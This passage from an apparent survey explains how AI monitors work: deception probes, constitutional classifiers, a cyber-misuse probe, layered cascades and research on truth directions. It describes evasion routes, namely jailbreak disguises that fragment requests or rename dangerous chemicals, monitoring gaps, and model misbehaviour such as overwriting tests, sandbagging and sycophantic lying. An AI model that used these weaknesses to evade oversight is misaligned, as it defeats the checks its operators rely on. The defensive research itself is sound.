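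Natarajan and colleagues ran two further tests of whether an operator could choose a good probe in advance. In one, they generated a new test set for each of the 16 types of deception by prompting the model to engage in it or avoid it, using different wording from the training instructions. The matching probe beat the default on 12 of the 16 sets and ranked among the top three on 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Some scores were nearly perfect, such as 0.999 for evasion and 0.993 for hoaxes.

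This supports choosing probes by type of deception, but the conditions were favourable. Both the training and the test data came from instructions to deceive in a particular way, so they matched more closely than an operator could expect with a model that deceives unprompted. On several of the test sets, including evasion and hoaxes, many of the other probes also did well. The researchers accept that a narrow probe is probably detecting, in part, a general intent to deceive. For half of the types, the matching probe did not rank in the top three.

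For the other test, they randomly split each of the original ten sets in half ten times. Each time, they chose the best narrow probe on one half and checked its rank on the other. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, against 6% by chance, and finished in the top three 67% of the time. On lies under pressure, they chose the same probe in nine of the ten splits. The rankings were much less stable for doubling down on lies, with a rank correlation of only 0.20 between the halves.

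An operator with labelled examples of the feared behaviour can therefore choose a narrow probe with some confidence, but could also train a probe directly on those examples. As a reference point, the researchers trained probes on 80% of each test set and tested them on the rest. These probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, compared with 0.797 for the best instruction-pair probes. Because the training and test data came from the same source, the high scores may reflect peculiarities of that source. They do not show how such a probe would perform on the same kind of lie in a new setting.

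The signals for the sixteen types overlap. Across all test replies, the scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were nearly interchangeable, with correlations of 0.84–0.97. The probes for overt lies, concealment, bluffs, impersonation, partial truths and dishonesty under pressure formed a looser group, and those for backstabbing, hoaxes and pretence formed a third. The probe for counterfeit evidence did not group with any other. The control probes grouped separately from the rest.

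These clusters weaken the case for very fine distinctions. An operator who runs one probe for white lies and another for forgery gets almost the same alerts from both. The probes that did best on lies under pressure and on deliberate underperformance also belong to one cluster, so a single probe of intermediate breadth might cover both. On the other hand, the clusters partly weaken the objection that many monitors produce many false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1% each, four independent monitors would together flag about 4% of harmless cases, instead of the 15% for sixteen.

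The narrow pairs do not necessarily make a better general detector either. Cooney and colleagues trained one probe on the varied pairs and compared it with the default across 31 models, using prompts that gave the models many different motives to lie. The varied-pair probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81, against 0.84 for the default. The effect differed greatly between similar models. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B. On Gemma 2 9B, the model in the original experiments, it fell from 0.77 to 0.73. Because the test mixed many threats and gave them all to one probe, it does not refute the case for matching a probe to a known threat. But the results do suggest that an operator would have to check each pair again on each new model.

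Natarajan and colleagues expect narrow probes to be more precise on the most serious threats but to miss lies outside their scope. Their AUC figures cannot confirm this. A narrow target is also rarer, which makes high precision harder to achieve. If one deceptive reply in ten involves concealment, a concealment monitor with the same recall as a general monitor needs a tenth of the general monitor's false positive rate to match its precision. The comparison of narrow probes covers only one small model answering questions and holding conversations in English. It is not known whether the results carry over to agents that plan and use tools.

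### One harm area in writing

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are text monitors with a narrow target. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers, one that checks what users send to the company's Claude models and one that checks what the models send back. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. The researchers worry most about an amateur who needs reliable answers at every step of making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

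The target comes from a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted content. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, along with ways around the controls on buying them. The permitted list is much longer. It includes harmless chemistry, such as that of baking and batteries, and everyday requests such as making a sandwich. It also includes harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as creating ransomware, building a bomb or planning an assassination. The builders trained the guards to let these through, so stopping them is left to the model's safety training and other safeguards.

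The researchers turned the lists into training data using a language model that had no safety training. It wrote requests for every category and then both harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed any refusals. The researchers created more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, then added ordinary harmless text. Changing the target requires editing the lists and generating new data, but not collecting examples by hand.

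They then fine-tuned language models on this data. The input guard reads the whole request and gives a verdict. The output guard estimates after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as the estimate crosses a threshold. Training penalises the output guard at every token for the difference between its estimate and the label of the full answer, so it learns to recognise a harmful answer early.

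In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks on a prototype, no participant found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The improved version, which targeted chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 ordinary ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added an estimated 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Those figures date from January 2025. Anthropic's later Constitutional Classifiers++ reduces the added compute by using a probe that needs little compute to select what a larger classifier examines.

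The permitted list mattered as much as the forbidden one. Adding the examples made from it improved robustness by more than 40% compared with guards that trained without them but still used the pool of ordinary text. Leaving out any one of its three groups, including the harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, made the guards worse. A guard that learns what lies just outside the target can use a stricter threshold without blocking more innocent users.

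By contrast, guards did worse when built from a model that had already learned to avoid harmful content than when built from a raw pretrained model. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the model trained to avoid harm may, for example, treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, which conflicts with the finer line their constitution draws. This is some of the more direct evidence that a broad idea of harm can make it harder to detect a narrow kind of harm, although their explanation is a conjecture.

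Even a monitor with a well-defined target produces false alarms for people whose work is close to that target. The guards blocked a further 3.4% of conversations about harmless chemistry, about nine times the increase on ordinary traffic, so an average over all users understates how often chemists are wrongly blocked. The guards also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. Larger guards made fewer of these errors, which suggests that the smaller ones were not capable enough at chemistry.

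The guards also have one broad rule. They block any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a private language, whatever the message is about, because they cannot assess content written in one. The experiments did not isolate the benefit of a narrow target, since they included no guard for harm in general. The rival guards were language models with prompts describing the same chemical-weapons task, so the comparison shows the value of training on the constitution's data.

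### A probe for cyber misuse

Reflection AI has built a narrow monitor that reads the activations of its model Beam instead of text. The monitor, described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), is a probe trained to detect both harmful requests and harmful help with cyberattacks. It scores every token and carries a running summary of the conversation from one token to the next, so an earlier request can make a later command look suspicious. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion.

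Cyber misuse is hard to monitor because defenders and attackers do similar things. Under the policy, writing a security patch is harmless and deploying a worm is harmful, but whether scanning a network is harmful depends on its purpose. A language model therefore labels the training data in two stages. It first divides each conversation into segments of one request, action or explanation each. It then works through a fixed graph of policy questions about each segment, using the earlier conversation as context. If an answer is uncertain, it answers more specific questions or follows both branches. The segment receives a label only if all the possible branches lead to the same verdict.

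This procedure left fewer than 100 of the more than 117,000 segments in the test data without a label. That supports the claim that a specific policy makes labelling easier, but it does not show that the labelling model's verdicts were correct. In harmful conversations, the probe flagged some segments that had been labelled harmless. When the researchers looked at these, many appeared to contain harmful content.

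Labelling segments instead of whole conversations helped the probe find where the harm occurred. The researchers trained matched pairs of probes, one on segment labels and one on conversation labels, and measured AUC over false positive rates up to 10%, scaled so that guessing gives 0.5. The segment-trained probes scored about 0.90 at locating harmful requests, and the conversation-trained probes scored about 0.60–0.65. The conversation-trained probes were slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm. Location matters if the system has to block a harmful request and then let the model's refusal through.

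For the main comparison, the researchers set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. On the test data, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful segments, and a text monitor built on Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The probe also flagged more harmless segments, 10.8% compared with 7.2%. Over whole conversations, the two monitors had almost the same recall, 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for the text monitor. The probe's advantage was mainly in locating harm within conversations. This advantage persisted across thresholds, with the probe scoring 0.884 for segments on the same restricted AUC and the text monitor scoring 0.781.

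Kimi K3 received the same cyber policy in its prompt, so both monitors had a narrow target and the comparison does not test narrow monitors against broad ones. They differed in that the probe had trained on about a million labelled segments, while Kimi K3 is a general model that made a single judgement about each segment. On requests without a long conversation around them, the text monitors did better at low false positive rates. In a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 0.03%, though Kimi K3 judged each session as a whole.

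Even with one fixed target, the probe needed varied data. When Alfano and colleagues trained it only on conversations from their automated attacks, it scored 0.698 on conversations from real use and from outside suppliers. Including such conversations in a training set of about the same size raised that score to 0.836 and lowered the score on the automated attacks by 0.007. Performance was still improving at a million segments.

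Extending the method to another harm, such as help with biological weapons, would require suitable training data, a clear policy and evaluations specific to that harm. Each new model also needs a new probe, because a probe reads the activations of one model. The researchers hope eventually to build probes that take a description of the target while the model is running, so that an operator could change the target without training another probe.

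## The case for combining monitors of different breadth

An operator can run several monitors at once, each with a different target. A company that sells a coding agent might use one probe for stolen passwords and another for deception in general, and have a language model review whatever either probe flags. Supporters of this approach hope to keep a narrow monitor's accuracy on known threats and still have some chance of noticing unknown ones.

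How the operator connects the monitors matters as much as what they target. Monitors that run side by side all check the same traffic, and an alert from any of them counts. Together they cover everything that any one of them covers, but the operator also gets all their false alarms. In a cascade, each later stage checks only the cases that the previous stage passes on, so it can remove false alarms but can't recover a case that an earlier stage has cleared. A broad reviewer behind a narrow first stage therefore never receives most of the misbehaviour it could have recognised.

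### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose an operator has a cheap monitor with a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 5%, and a costly one with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 2%. The operator connects them in a cascade, which raises an alert only if both flag the case. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

recall = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

false positive rate = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%

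Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are bad. The first monitor, which uses less compute, flags 95 of the bad cases and 495 of the harmless ones. The second monitor reads only those 590 cases and flags about 86 bad ones and 10 harmless ones, a precision of about 90%. On its own, the second monitor would have read all 10,000 cases and raised 90 correct alerts and 198 false ones, a precision of 31%. The cascade misses four or five more bad cases, but it raises far fewer false alarms, and the second monitor reads only about a seventeenth as many cases.

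Independence is a strong assumption, because the cases that mislead the first stage are likely to mislead the second too. For example, a security tester's harmless question about a known exploit looks like an attack to almost any monitor. The table compares independent errors with the opposite extreme, where the two monitors' errors overlap as much as their error rates allow. It also gives the figures for running the same monitors in parallel.

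| Arrangement | Measure | Independent errors | Greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Recall | 0.855 | 0.90 |
| Cascade | False positive rate | 0.1% | 2% |
| Side by side | Recall | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| Side by side | False positive rate | 6.9% | 5% |

In a cascade, overlapping errors do harm by increasing false alarms. If the cheap monitor also raises every one of the costly monitor's false alarms, the false positive rate is twenty times what it would be if the errors were independent, and the first stage saves computation without making the alerts more precise. If the cheap monitor shares only half of them, the rate is 1%, still ten times the rate for independent errors. Overlapping misses slightly raise the cascade's recall, because fewer bad cases are caught by one monitor and missed by the other. When the monitors run side by side, overlapping misses do the harm, because the share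 of bad cases that both monitors miss can rise from 0.5% to 5%.

An operator who combines monitors therefore needs to know how often they fail on the same cases. This can't be worked out from their separate error rates, so the operator has to run both monitors on the same labelled examples and count the shared errors.

### A probe that defers when it is uncertain

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds for their cyber-misuse probe at Google DeepMind. The probe scores every prompt S, and the score p(S) determines what happens next:

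- if p(S) ≤ τ₁, the system clears the prompt;
- if τ₁ < p(S) < τ₂, a language model reads the prompt and decides;
- if p(S) ≥ τ₂, the system flags the prompt without asking the language model.

The language model gives a second opinion only on uncertain cases. Unlike the cascade in the invented example, this one keeps the probe's result whenever the score is very high or very low. The language model therefore can't correct a false alarm with a very high score, but it also can't overturn a correct result at either extreme.

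The simplest way to set the two thresholds is to move the same distance up and down from the probe's ordinary threshold. A wider band sends more prompts to the language model and costs more. The researchers improved on this by letting the two thresholds move separately. They measured the cost and error of the possible pairs on validation data and looked for those with the lowest error at a given cost.

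With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone while calling Flash on fewer than 10% of prompts. The researchers put its cost at roughly a fiftieth of running Flash on every prompt. If every prompt cost the same to check, that would mean calling Flash on only 2% of them. The two figures may come from different threshold settings, or the prompts sent to Flash may have been shorter than average.

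The evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for better accuracy. Most of the settings had overlapping error bars, and the researchers found the best setting by looking at the test results. The error is also a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary prompts 25 times as much as those on harmless security questions. An operator who serves mainly security professionals would use other weights and might get a different ranking.

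Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error. This means that at the extremes of the probe's range, the probe performed better than Flash by this measure. The two monitors' separate results help explain why a combination could beat both. The probe here is the one the researchers selected for the cascade experiments.

| Test set | Error | Flash | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
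| Attacks inside known jailbreaks | Missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Missed | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks that a language model rewrote as stories | Missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| Short, harmless security questions | Flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts | Flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The probe did better on known jailbreaks and very long prompts, while Flash did better on stories and gradual escalation. Their weaknesses differ, but averages over whole test sets don't show how often both fail on the same prompt. The cascade also loses Flash's advantage on any story the probe scores low, because it never passes that story to Flash.

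Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage gave worse results than using Flash at every level of cost, even though the researchers excluded the cost of Pro's reasoning.

### Judging request and reply together

Anthropic's 2025 guards used one classifier for user inputs and another for model outputs. The company's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around them. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question across several functions in a piece of code and ask the model to put it together, so that the input classifier received only fragments. Or the attacker could have the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so that the output classifier received what looked like a recipe.

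Both guards can fail here because each sees only half of the evidence, and combining their scores helps little if each half looks harmless by itself. The researchers therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, a single language model that reads the request and then checks the reply in batches as the monitored model writes it, with the whole conversation as context.

The researchers compared the old and new designs by paying people to attack them. Each attacker had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. Because a system could look more robust just by refusing more, the researchers set both systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations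 with chatbots.

Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, which is about half the rate. These counts are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. If the new design were as vulnerable as the old one, we would expect about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and would see two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The attackers' own reports also suggest an improvement. Four attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

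The attacks often made the model less capable. When the researchers applied two of them to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's ability less.

### From two text classifiers to a probe

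The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the old pair of guards. To reduce this, the researchers put a smaller exchange classifier in front of it. Anything the small classifier flagged went to the larger one instead of being refused, so many false alarms were acceptable at the first stage. They set the small classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks from their earlier tests, and about 10% of traffic went on to the larger classifier.

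The cost of a two-stage cascade per case is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the stages and e is the share of cases that reach the second. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one. With c₂ = 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, which is also the share that the researchers report. Most of the money goes on the cheap monitor, because it reads everything.

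A probe almost eliminates that computation. In the final system, a linear probe scores every exchange. If it escalates one, the second stage combines the scores of a probe and a text classifier. This system needed about an eighth as much computation as the cascade without probes, and less than a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. On real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

The probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange, and the early parts of a harmful reply can be harmless. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's raw scores over a sliding window of tokens and gave more weight in training to the tokens that matter most for the verdict. A single odd token is then less likely to trigger an alert, and the probe can treat a reply as harmless until it becomes harmful.

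Over more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no participant found a universal jailbreak that consistently got highly detailed answers to all the questions. The final system also had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities among those the team tested. The first result deserves some caution because participants in the bounty programme had also found no jailbreak that got full answers to every question from the earlier two-stage system. Experts outside the programme did find one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

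### Why different types of monitor can make different mistakes

Combining a probe with a text classifier worked better than using either alone, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the two pick up complementary signals. The benefit of averaging depends on how closely the errors are related. If two scores have the same amount of random error, with variance σ² each and correlation ρ between the errors, the error in their average has variance

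σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

With unrelated errors, averaging halves the variance. With a correlation of 0.8, it removes only a tenth.

A probe and a text classifier are plausibly less correlated than two text classifiers are. A text classifier has to interpret a disguised request without help, whereas a probe reads the internal states of the model that is about to answer, and that model must interpret the request well enough to give a useful reply. If a user uses a riddle to ask for a poison, a small text classifier may not solve the riddle, but the solution may leave a trace in the larger model's activations. Two text classifiers with similar training would probably both fail.

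Probes and text classifiers still share some sources of error, such as wrong labels in the same training data or a policy that leaves out a threat. A combination that outperforms each monitor alone does not prove that mixing types caused the gain, since two text classifiers with partly different errors would also do better together. The Gemini results give some independent support for mixing types, because there the probe and the language model were also weak against different kinds of attack.

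### Mixing costs and mixing breadth

Both cascades combine monitors that use little compute with monitors that use more, but neither combines broad and narrow ones. Every stage of the Google DeepMind system looks for cyber misuse, and every stage of Anthropic's looks for help with the same group of weapons. As *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) points out, both systems deal with misuse by users, so neither addresses problems such as a model that learns to evade its own probes. Their success is good evidence for running a light check first and a more careful one second, but it isn't evidence about whether the first check should be broader than the second.

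The high-stakes probe that McKenzie and colleagues propose as a first filter comes closer to combining broad and narrow targets. It selects conversations in which a mistake would matter, and a later monitor could look for one specified behaviour in them. The final alerts would cover only that behaviour in conversations that look important, so the whole system would share the filter's weakness in routine sessions.

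The reverse order limits the broad monitor to cases that the narrow one flags. Suppose a probe for cyber misuse passes flagged conversations to a language model prompted to check for any kind of harm. The language model might detect fraud in one of those conversations, but it would receive very little of the fraud in the rest of the traffic. Developers could add a newly discovered threat to its prompt in minutes, but the probe would still clear most cases of that threat until they retrained it. Sending the language model a small random sample of cleared conversations would at least give it a chance to catch what the probe was missing.

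Running monitors side by side avoids this restriction, so it is the more natural way to combine different breadths. The operator can set a sensitive threshold on a narrow monitor for the most worrying threat, and a stricter one on a broad monitor for other threats. If a threat is outside the narrow monitor's target, only the broad monitor is likely to catch it, so the high combined recall in the invented example would not apply. The operator also has to divide a limited number of false alarms between the two, so the more the broad monitor raises on vague suspicions, the fewer are left for monitoring the known danger.

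OpenAI has both narrow and broad monitors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes activation classifiers that detect cyber abuse by users, which the company added to its safeguards with GPT-5.6. They operate alongside the model's refusal training, other safety classifiers and a search for threats after the event. The company has a separate, much broader system for misconduct by the models themselves.

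### OpenAI's layers for misalignment

The internal system that OpenAI described in October 2026 has four automated layers before any human responds: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation. All four look for misalignment in general, so the layers of this cascade, too, differ mainly in how much they cost to run and how deeply they inspect.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the version running in August in more detail. Activation classifiers score every token the model generates and escalate possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more computation. The investigators check the agent's tool use, its reasoning where available and its full sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

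That is a broad target compared with chemical weapons or cyberattacks, but it still has limits. An agent that overwrites `run_tests()` might count as defeating a safeguard if the investigator regards tests as safeguards. A model that deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation fits none of the four targets well. The description also gives these targets only for the investigators and doesn't specify what the activation classifiers learned to detect. Because the classifiers determine what the investigators see, the classifiers' training could make the whole system narrower than its later stages suggest.

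A likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers a highest-priority alert that pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is only practical if such alerts are rare.

A monitor's target also matters less if the monitor doesn't cover the traffic. OpenAI previously concentrated on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, and did not monitor every training run or internal use that involved tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its model Sol. In August, when the company decided that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to every use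 of Astra with tools.

Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors, according to OpenAI, though the figure varies widely between workloads. Anthropic's 2025 guards added a similar share to look for one kind of weapon. The workloads are too different to compare closely, but the similarity suggests that a cascade can inspect much more broadly and deeply using about the same share of computation that a narrow text monitor once needed.

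OpenAI evaluates the layers by testing them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and having testers try to get past them. These methods have different gaps. Recorded incidents are ones that somebody noticed, so a high detection rate on them may overstate how much unnoticed misbehaviour a monitor would catch. Simulated attacks depend on what their designers can imagine, which is the same limitation that broad monitors were meant to overcome.

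An audit can reveal unexpected misses only if it includes sessions that no layer flagged. Random sampling is the obvious method, but it can't rule out rare misbehaviour. If reviewers examine n random unflagged sessions and find no misbehaviour, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. For a sample of 10,000, that bound is 3 in 10,000, which would still allow up to 3,000 undetected cases across ten million sessions.

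### Probes as evidence for the reviewer

A probe can also help after a case has reached the second stage. A language model that investigates a suspicious session could receive a lie detector's score for each sentence of the agent's report, with almost no extra compute. If the sentence saying that all tests passed had an unusually high score, the reviewer would have a reason to check the test results and might find the replaced `run_tests()`.

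This use calls for a different kind of probe and a different test. A first-stage probe has to catch nearly everything at a tolerable false positive rate, so it can be judged by its recall at a fixed false positive rate. A probe that assists a reviewer should be judged by how much it improves the reviewer's accuracy. It could be valuable even with an unimpressive AUC if it points to details that the reviewer tends to overlook.

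However, the reviewer may trust the probe too much or count the same evidence twice. In the invented example, 95 of the 590 cases that reach the second stage are bad, or 16%. The cheap monitor's flag has already raised the probability from 1% to 16%, because a bad case is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one. If the reviewer starts from 16% and treats the same flag as new evidence, it multiplies the odds of 95 to 495 by 19 again and wrongly arrives at a probability of 78%.

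One way to prevent this is to train the reviewer to take into account how it received the case. Another is to withhold the overall score and show only which sentences scored higher or lower than the rest of the session. These relative scores help the reviewer decide where to look, without counting the overall suspicion that triggered the escalation a second time.

Using probes this way also lets an operator combine broad and narrow monitors without narrowing what the system covers. A concealment probe at the second stage would only annotate cases that a broader monitor had already selected, and the reviewer could still raise an alert about something other than concealment. If the same probe ran at the first stage, it would clear every case that didn't look like concealment.

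## Whether misbehaviour has one internal signal or several

Whether one broad probe can replace several narrow ones depends partly on whether different kinds of misbehaviour share a direction in the monitored model's activations. A direction is a set of weights like those of a linear probe, with one weight for each number in a token's activations at a given layer (8,192 in Llama 3.3 70B). Two kinds of misbehaviour share a direction if bad cases of both tend to lie further along it than harmless ones.

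Researchers look for these directions indirectly, by testing transfer. They train a probe on one kind of misbehaviour and measure its AUC on another kind absent from the training data. A high AUC suggests a shared direction, unless the datasets also share an irrelevant feature, such as longer answers in the bad cases. A low AUC is harder to interpret. There may be no shared direction, or the probe may have missed it because there was an easier way to tell the training cases apart.

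### How a probe can miss a shared signal

Suppose that lies of any kind differ from honest statements by 2 units along a shared direction and by 8 units along a direction specific to that kind. All these directions are at right angles, and random noise has a standard deviation of 1 along each. A simple probe takes its weights from the difference between the average lie and the average honest statement. If its builder uses equal numbers of n kinds, each specific part shrinks to 8/n, because it occurs in only one kind, while the shared part stays at 2. On a new kind of lie, only the shared part helps:

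AUC = Φ(√(2n / (n + 16)))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The table compares this invented model with one whose lies have only the specific directions.

| Kinds in training | Shared signal: AUC on trained kinds | Shared signal: AUC on a new kind | No shared signal: AUC on trained kinds | No shared signal: AUC on a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
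| 2 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 28 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

A probe trained on one kind of lie scores only 0.63 on a new kind, even though a probe pointing exactly along the shared direction would score 0.92 on all of them. A researcher who saw only the 0.63 might wrongly conclude that the different kinds have almost nothing in common. Training on more kinds brings the probe closer to the shared direction but slightly lowers its accuracy on the kinds it was already trained on.

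Researchers can also mistake several unrelated signals for one shared signal. A probe trained on ten kinds of misbehaviour that share no signal still scores 0.96 on those ten, because it adds up ten separate signals. A high score on the kinds in the training data therefore doesn't prove that they share a signal. To check for one, researchers have to test the probe on a kind they left out of training.

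### Truth in ten datasets

Some earlier studies of how models represent truth found a direction that worked across many topics, while others found that probes failed as soon as the task changed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both findings can be right, because a model can contain general and specific directions at the same time.

They tested probes on ten datasets, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. Five contain true and false claims of different types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Three are existing tests in which a model deceives while trading on inside information, underperforming on purpose, or playing a role. They built the other two.

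One of these new datasets covers sycophancy, where the model tells users what they want to hear. The model first answered a science question on its own. The researchers then repeated the question with a short biography of a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie and paired it with a case in which the user had stated the model's original answer. In the other new dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. The researchers counted true statements there as lies because the user expects false ones.

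Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five types of claim also worked well on the other four and on some of the existing deception tests, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophancy and on the dataset with inverted expectations. A probe trained on inverted expectations scored about 0.28 on the ordinary claims, well below chance.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. So a single direction can separate honest from dishonest cases in all ten datasets, although training on one dataset often fails to find it. The direction can't simply represent whether a statement is true, because true statements must score as dishonest in one dataset and as honest in others.

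But the pooled probe was trained on examples from every domain, so its success resembles the 0.96 in the invented example and does not show how well it would detect an eleventh kind of lie. The transfer among the five types of claim is better evidence for a shared signal, because each probe worked on types that were not in its training data.

The number of signals a researcher finds also depends on how they define a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count falsehoods told in character as lies, so they would reverse the labels in the dataset with inverted expectations. The same probe on the same model could therefore fail under one definition and succeed under the other.

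### Measuring how similar two probes are

The usual way to compare two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Ying and colleagues found that the cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs with almost perfect transfer. They replaced it with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

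Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test data, which records how much they vary and which vary together. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

A two-dimensional example shows why Σ matters. Suppose one probe has the weights (1, 3) and the other (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is −0.8, so the probes appear to point in nearly opposite directions. But if the data have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second, the second dimension hardly affects either score, and the Mahalanobis similarity is 0.998. Real activations have a similar imbalance. In these experiments, nearly all the variation lay in fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions.

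The new measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUC across pairs of datasets (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This undermines earlier arguments that small cosines between probes mean truth must have many separate representations.

Some of that close fit follows from how the measure is defined. If a probe trained on the test domain ranks the test data almost perfectly, any probe that gives nearly the same scores must rank that data well too. The measure helps explain why a transfer failed, but training the test-domain probe requires labelled examples from that domain, so an operator can't use the measure to predict how a monitor will perform on an unknown threat.

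### General and specific directions together

Ying and colleagues separated the directions by training a probe on all domains, removing its direction from the activations, and training a new probe on what remained. After five rounds they had five directions at right angles to one another, each of which worked across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading.

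They then removed these five directions, along with others that only some domains shared, and trained new probes on each domain separately. These were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance elsewhere. In another experiment, they erased the information that identified one type of truth and retrained the probes. The retrained probes still transferred to some domains but failed on others, which suggests that some directions are shared by several domains but not all.

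It is less clear whether the model uses the general direction. The researchers altered the internal states of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B while it answered factual questions. Changes along most specific directions slightly strengthened its preference for the right answer, while a change along the general direction weakened that preference. One explanation they offer is that the general direction is only a sum of specific ones. A monitor can still use such a sum to detect the kinds of lie that went into it, but there is no reason to expect it to detect other kinds.

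Further training can also change how much of their internal signal different lies share. A base model has learned only to predict text, and a chat model has received further training to act as an assistant. Probes trained on four of the types of claim detected sycophancy with an AUC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. Other Llama models showed the same pattern, but two Qwen models showed it only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more strongly. So an operator who has shown that a broad probe works on one version of a model can't assume it will work on the next.

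### Effects of layer, task and wording

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report other reasons for failed transfer. They probed every layer of four models with 2–9 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities and arithmetic equations. The tasks became harder in steps, from the simplest statement, that Paris is in France, to harder ones, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany.

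The choice of layer could reverse a result. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on simple affirmative statements was almost perfect on them from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUC was near 0 on similar statements containing "not", so it ranked nearly every false statement as truer than the true ones. In the middle layers, the same training data produced a probe that worked on both kinds. The early layers seem to contain a direction that depends on whether the statement is negated, and a direction for truth itself becomes dominant only later. Someone who probed only layer 7 would have concluded that affirmative and negative statements have opposite signals.

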